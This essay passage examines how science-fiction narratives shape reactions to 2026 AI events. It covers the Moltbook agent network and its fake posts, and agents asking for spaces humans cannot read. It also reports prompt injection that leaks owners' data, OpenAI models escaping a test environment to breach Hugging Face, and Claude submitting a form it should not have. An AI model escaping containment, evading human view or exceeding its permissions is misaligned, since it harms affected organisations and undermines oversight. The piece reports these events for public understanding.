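People also use stories to make sense of events, and in early 2026 one event closely resembled an awakening plot. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had made an AI agent, now called OpenClaw, for everyday chores. It runs on the user's computer and can manage a calendar, read files, shop online and write emails. In late January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht wanted his agent to do more than answer his email, so he and the agent built Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents could post and people could only watch.

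Five days after Schlicht started work, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents as users. Many of their posts were practical, such as how to automate an Android phone. In others, agents complained about their owners or discussed the nature of existence. One agent founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a holy book. Another warned that "the humans are screenshotting us", and some called for places to talk where no human could read their posts.

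Axios' *No humans needed* described the technology world as "agog (and creeped out)". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Elon Musk described it as the "very early stages of the singularity". Others compared it to Skynet.

Much of the most alarming material was misleading. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the screenshots Karpathy had quoted were fake, as was a popular post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Several posts about secret communication between agents seem to have been advertisements for commercial services.

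The number of agents was misleading too. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or roughly one for every ninety agents. Gal Nagli, who led the work, had told his own agent to register a million users. He also found that he could pose as any agent and edit any post, so nobody could be sure which posts came from machines.

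Some of the posts were real. The blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent and found that it wrote posts much like the others. Claude, the model behind many of the agents, was already known to drift into talk about consciousness when copies of it converse. But a post about overthrowing humans isn't good evidence of a plan to do it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that the models know both Reddit and science fiction about AI very well, so an agent told to post something will write a Reddit-style comment full of familiar ideas about AI.

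Training on texts about AI can affect how language models behave, as well as which subjects they choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models on texts that differed in how they portrayed AI. Models trained on more texts about misbehaving AI misbehaved more in tests. Adding many texts about well-behaved AI reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. The effect may be weaker in much larger models with more elaborate training, and the added texts were synthetic documents, not novels. Still, the result makes it more plausible that an AI like HQU, in Gwern Branwen's story, could read about an evil AI and start to behave like it.

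Karpathy later called Moltbook a "dumpster fire", but this was only a partial reversal, because he had expressed doubts on the first day. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, quotes a post from that Friday night in which Karpathy said he didn't know whether people were getting a coordinated "skynet". He compared Moltbook to a toddler version of takeoff stories, then warned that it was certainly "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare".

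That duller warning proved correct. Wiz found that Moltbook had exposed private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million digital keys that agents use to prove their identity. Attackers could also trick an agent into sending out its owner's data by hiding instructions in an ordinary message. People watching for a machine uprising were focused on the least reliable part of the site, while careless programming had put real users at risk.

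The idea of such a network can frighten people even without the fake posts. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either social media for AI agents or AI applications designed around people. Those who read about the agents saw AI as a greater threat to human existence and tended to be more anxious about AI in general. Heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the effect.

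This result is hard to interpret because the comparison article, about helpful AI, may have reassured people. Some of the difference would then come from less fear in one group instead of more fear in the other. If the groups were equal, each had 85 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. The comparison between heavy and light users relied on even fewer people. The participants read non-fiction, so the experiment doesn't show that science fiction caused their reaction. It does count against the idea that only people unfamiliar with AI are frightened by it.

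### Outages and an escape

In November 2026 people suspected AI, apparently wrongly, of causing several outages. Within a week, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. In *A.I. Apocalypse* and *Terminator 3*, failures like these are the first sign that a program is taking over. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

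AI did have an indirect part in at least one of these events. Organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found in their software, and hasty repairs can cause new failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such a repair. In that explanation, AI found flaws faster than people could safely fix them, which anyone looking for a hostile machine would have missed.

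The July incident was different because OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and really did break into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The full extent of the incident became known between two rounds of research into how voters respond to warnings about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script in favour of safety rules.

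In late July, the script backed its warning of catastrophe by noting that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to them.

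The August participants also began to mention films and television shows, naming *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), in which lorries and household machines attack people. Engagious had encouraged this by admitting in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. The films seem to have given people a familiar way to talk about the incident once they knew it was real.

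These findings come from a firm that was looking for an effective message. It changed other parts of the script between rounds and gives no figures for the size of the effect. The groups are still useful evidence about what makes a warning believable, because the people in July had presumably seen the same films as the people in August. Neither decades of films about Skynet nor the executives had convinced the conservatives that AI could be catastrophic, but an account of something that had already happened did much more to convince them.

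### False alarms and missed warnings

Stories can therefore lead people to take a few fake screenshots or a week of computer failures as signs of an AI takeover. They can also lead people to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a well-founded warning because it reminds them of a film.

So far, the false alarms have done fairly little harm. Journalists and security researchers exposed the fake Moltbook posts within days, and officials played down the link between the outages just as quickly. People who sold shares because of Citrini's memo may have lost money, but a rebuttal appeared by the end of the week.

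Warnings can go unheeded for much longer. Specialists took Ware's paper seriously, but it had little effect on policy for 16 years. When Reagan raised the subject, the politicians around him struggled not to laugh, because he had got it from a film and had recently proposed shooting down missiles with lasers. If Vessey had treated the question as a joke, the film would have made the warning easier to ignore.

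The two mistakes are also connected, since people who have heard many false alarms have a good reason to ignore the next one. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 incidents that resemble science fiction are serious. People raise the alarm over 9 of these, but also over 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are about something serious. Someone who ignores every alarm will be right eleven times out of twelve, but will dismiss 9 of the 10 serious incidents.

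Reagan avoided both mistakes by asking somebody who could find out. The same approach would have worked for Moltbook, where checking the database settled more than arguing about Skynet did. Resemblance to a film is poor evidence for or against a real danger, especially now that AI models have been trained on the scripts and can imitate them on request.

But the main obstacle may be lack of awareness rather than disbelief. Most people in the August groups hadn't heard the news about OpenAI's models, and less dramatic incidents are even less likely to reach them. In October, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted a form it should have left alone. The incident resembles a scene from *Avogadro Corp*, which few people have read.
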